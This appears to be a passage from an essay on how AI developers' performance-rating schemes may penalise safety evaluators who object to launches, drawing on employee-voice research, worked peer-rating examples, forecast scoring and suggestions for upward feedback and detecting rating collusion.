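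- In a second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain's new music department. Leaders gave lower evaluations to members who challenged more, and endorsed their suggestions less.

The restaurant study alone does not rule out the possibility that weaker managers complain more. The first experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because its participants saw only the written materials. In UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), Burris said of an earlier version of the research that people also saw challengers as less competent and less dedicated.

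None of these people had a job that consisted of finding fault. A safety lead expects his evaluators to challenge launches and may rate them well for it, but he is less likely to expect them to challenge a test he designed.

Researchers also distinguish *promotive* voice (suggestions for doing things better) from *prohibitive* voice (warnings about something harmful). *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that job performance tended to be higher among people who made more suggestions and lower among those who gave more warnings. The evaluator gave a warning by stating that the test could not have shown whether the filter fails.

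These are correlations, so they don't prove that warnings cause the lower scores. People in badly run teams have more to warn about, and their performance may suffer for the same reason. When Chamberlin and colleagues combined both kinds of voice, the link with performance was moderate and positive, but it was no longer significant once they controlled for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped beyond those tasks.

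Other research is more encouraging. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) examined how speaking up relates to dismissals and to the performance ratings managers give. According to the FIU Center for Leadership's *Are you speaking up and being heard?*, the study covered 335 restaurant general managers and more than 7,000 employees, and managers generally thought better of employees who spoke up. The very low ratings went to employees who believed they contributed a lot when their manager thought they contributed little. A written objection may help a little, because a manager can't easily overlook it, but the manager may still consider it worthless.

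Burris et al. (2022) set out both lines of research and describe the worrying possibility that a supervisor gives an employee a lower rating for ideas that would have improved objective results. An appraisal based only on the supervisor's opinion would never reveal this.

A manager's closeness to the critic may matter too. MacMillan et al. (2020) write that employees consider warnings particularly risky. According to the Mendoza account of the research, managers accepted warnings more readily from people they didn't feel they had a strong relationship with. So the evaluator can't assume that years of getting on well with her manager will protect her.

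Burris mostly studied people in charge, and the case that peers do the same is weaker. *Can voice harm team performance?* describes tests on 87 laboratory teams and 49 teams of US Air Force officers. Warnings mostly had no significant effect on personal conflict within teams, or reduced it, although the researcher had expected them to cause it, especially where trust was low. Conflict isn't the same as a low rating, but the result suggests that colleagues can take a warning without it leading to personal conflict.

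Repetition may also affect how people see her. Newton (2018), in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, points out that the usual measures count how often someone speaks up, so they treat raising ten problems the same as raising one problem ten times. He calls the first "patrolling" and the second "alarming", and suggests that listeners may tune out someone who keeps raising the same problem. An evaluator who complains about single-request testing at every launch would be alarming in this sense. Before her manager marks her down for it, he should check whether anyone fixed the problem.

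### Six peers and one objection

Suppose the evaluator opposed the launch, and six peers rate her a month later. Four of them worked on the launch and give her 2 out of 5. The other two didn't, and give her 4. Her average is (4 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 6, or 2.67.

That number depends heavily on who happened to rate her. If only two of the six raters had worked on the launch, and opinions within each group were the same, her average would have been 3.33. If the company averaged each group separately and gave the two groups equal weight, it would be 3.0. The company might pay her differently in each case, even though her work was the same.

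The split suggests that the launch team punished her, but doesn't quite prove it. If the launch had nothing to do with the scores, and four people gave a 2 and two gave a 4 for other reasons, the two 4s would still come from exactly the two outsiders one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two people out of six. The four may also have seen things the two didn't. For example, she may have been right about the filter but insulted the engineer who built it.

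The company has several ways to find out more.

| Remedy | What it adds in her case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use only raters without a stake in the launch | Her average becomes 4 | Two raters are few, and they saw less of the dispute |
| Score the quality of her evidence separately | A judgement of the objection that doesn't depend on whether anyone liked it | Scorers may recognise her work |
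| Review her forecasts against what happened | Some evidence of whether her warnings come true | Slow, and a successful warning can look wrong |
| Compare ratings before and after the objection | Shows whether the launch team's opinion of her changed | Doesn't show why it changed |

Removing the four raters is the quickest remedy and probably the crudest. It would leave two peers, for whom the formula for combining raters gives a reliability of only 0.54, against 0.78 for six. Deciding who has no stake is also hard, since almost everyone at the company owns shares. The personnel department could look for replacements among colleagues who worked with her on earlier launches, which would raise the reliability again without asking anyone to judge a dispute they were part of.

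Two qualified people from another team read her one-page objection without her name on it and score her evidence. They mark how well the page covers what any written objection needs, such as a specific claim and support from the logs. They shouldn't know what the launch review decided. The company can mix her page with several others, including reports that found no problem, so that the scorers aren't reading only objections. The form should rate her manners separately. If she did insult the engineer, her manager can tell her so without lowering the mark for her evidence.

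Forecasts take longer to assess. One common measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The evaluator gave a 60% chance that someone would get past the filter within three months, and the head of safety gave 5%.

| Outcome | Evaluator (60%) | Head of safety (5%) |
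|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past the filter | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Nobody does | 0.36 | 0.0025 |

A single launch is too little evidence to judge either of them. A more serious problem arises if the company listens to her, spends a week testing long conversations, and finds and fixes the hole. Nobody then gets past the filter, so she scores 0.36 even though her warning worked. When an objection leads to a change, the company should therefore judge her by what the extra tests found. The later outcome is a fairer test if nothing was changed.

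The last remedy uses the names held by the outside firm to compare raters' scores with those they gave the year before. Suppose the four people from the launch gave her an average of 3.5 the year before and 2 this year, while the other two averaged 4 both times. Strictness alone can't explain why the four lowered their scores, but bad behaviour on her part during the dispute still could.

Comparing feedback from two different years requires the same raters in both, and reorganisations may move them to different teams. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that some AI labs reorganise constantly.

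A sensible scheme would combine these. If ratings from people who worked on the disputed launch fall by more than one point, her peer score stays at the previous year's level. The blind scorers then read her objection, and someone other than her manager decides her rating for that cycle. Otherwise her rating would depend on the manager whose test she had called inadequate, and the evidence that managers penalize critics is stronger than the evidence that peers do.

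### What AI developers reward

A fair rating won't help a safety employee much if the company promotes people for something else. In September 2026, Reuters reported that current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said AI labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. The researchers said this in video testimonies collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post).

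Palisade was gathering the views of people who are worried about AI, so those people may be more critical than their colleagues. Celebration is also different from pay, and a company could applaud the people who built a model while quietly giving the tester an equally good rating. Still, staff learn what their employer values partly by seeing whom it celebrates.

Ali and colleagues found a more formal version of the same thing in their interviews with ethics staff. The technology companies set "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and were likely to evaluate people on their contribution to these. Anyone who delayed a product to examine an ethical problem therefore risked a promotion. One interviewee said quarterly goals would get in the way no matter how much people wanted to do a good job. Another said being very loud about putting on the brakes was risky because the process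 had no place for it.

The interviewees had different answers to this. One avoided words like "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. In the researchers' terms, she turned warnings into suggestions, and the meta-analysis offers some support for doing so. The evaluator can do the same by proposing a week of testing. But some warnings can't be phrased positively, and a company that gives better ratings to people who phrase theirs positively will hear fewer of those warnings.

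Another had been told that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make an ethics measure one of the North Star metrics. That might work for safety, depending on the measure. If a developer rewards a team for the share of safeguard tests its models pass, the evaluator's manager has one more reason to keep the tests narrow. Rewarding the number of flaws found would encourage staff to report trivial ones. A bonus for a few well-evidenced findings each year would be harder to game, if people outside the team chose the findings and included those showing that a danger was overstated.

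The Institute for PR suggests rewarding both the employees who make suggestions and the managers who act on them. Rewarding the managers is easy to forget, but if an evaluator gets a prize for finding a gap and her manager gets only embarrassment, he will try to prevent similar findings.

Google is unusual in that it has described its upward feedback in some detail. Laszlo Bock, who ran its personnel department for a decade, wrote in 2015 that staff rated their managers in a regular survey and that the results did not directly affect the managers' pay. One of the questions Google later published asks whether a manager values a team member's perspective even when it differs from the manager's own, which is close to what a safety team needs to know. This doesn't mean that Google DeepMind's safety leads receive such ratings today, or that anyone looks at them before a promotion.

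None of this shows how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would rate an evaluator who delayed a launch. Someone considering a job there, or sitting on the board, could ask a few questions. Who rates a safety evaluator, and did any of those raters work on the launches she reviewed? In the past two years, has the company promoted anyone whose main achievement was to stop or delay something? Does a safety lead's bonus depend on the launch date?

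### Getting the lead to act on his results

Managers in Walker and Smither's five-year study improved more when they met their direct reports to discuss the ratings, so the scheme should require these meetings. What the manager does in the meeting probably matters too.

In a field experiment published in *Organization Science* as *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received in the past. A year later, the teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt psychologically safer, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect.

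Follow-up interviews suggested why. Leaders who asked for criticism sometimes became defensive when they got it, or didn't act on it, and they gradually stopped asking. Leaders who shared criticism they had received had more or less publicly committed to continue doing so. Their staff began to talk about their own weaknesses and gave the leaders more useful advice. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most leadership studies offer, though Coutifaris and Grant measured how safe people felt, not whether a warning reached anyone in time.

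The evaluator's manager could open the meeting by saying, "My lowest score was for passing on doubts without softening them. My boss told me something similar two years ago, after I cut a paragraph from a test report because I thought it would start an argument. At the next launch I'll send every written doubt to the review in the writer's own words. Tell me if I don't."

He should choose carefully what he shares. A score from ten people, or a remark his boss made to him, doesn't identify anyone on the team. If he reads out a comment about long conversations in other languages, everyone will assume the evaluator wrote it.

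After the next launch, his boss should ask him whether he did what he promised. The review's records will show whether he did, so nobody has to wait a year for another round of ratings.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

Uniformly high scores are the most common warning sign. If every safety lead averages between 4.4 and 4.7, they may all be excellent, or their staff may have decided that honesty isn't worth it. The company can check the scores against its records. If the leads average 4.6 for passing doubts to the launch review, but the review's minutes record no doubts all year, then either the evaluators had none or the score can't be trusted.

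Peers can trade high ratings. Suppose six leads rate one another, and two agree to give each other a 5. If the other four give each of them a 3, both average 3.4 instead of 3.0, which could be enough to move them up the ranking. The outside firm can look for pairs who rate each other far above what everyone else gives them. One such pair may just work well together, but it is worth talking to the people involved if there are several pairs, or if a pair appears only in years when ratings affect a promotion.

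The trade can also be unspoken. A lead who knows that a colleague's test was not thorough may say nothing and expect the same courtesy when his own test is reviewed. Comparing scores will not reveal this, but an outside evaluator might if they find the same kind of gap in both teams' work.

Raters who don't trust the firm may tick "I had no chance to see" to avoid giving a low score, and a rise in these answers is easy to miss. If the evaluator's colleagues sat through a meeting in which her manager rejected her objection, and most of them say they have never seen him reject one, the form is no longer collecting honest answers.

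The company should also check every year whether people who filed an objection lost more points than people who didn't. With perhaps ten objections a year, it may need several years of data to reach a conclusion, and it shouldn't publish the figures in a way that identifies the objectors.

Managers who receive anonymous comments often try to work out who wrote them, and they can be confident and wrong. Suppose the manager tells the evaluator he knows she wrote the comment about his softening her finding, when one of the red-teamers wrote it. She has to deny it, and he may not believe her. The red-teamer, meanwhile, learns how the manager would have confronted him. The company should treat any attempt to identify a rater as misconduct, whether or not the guess was right.
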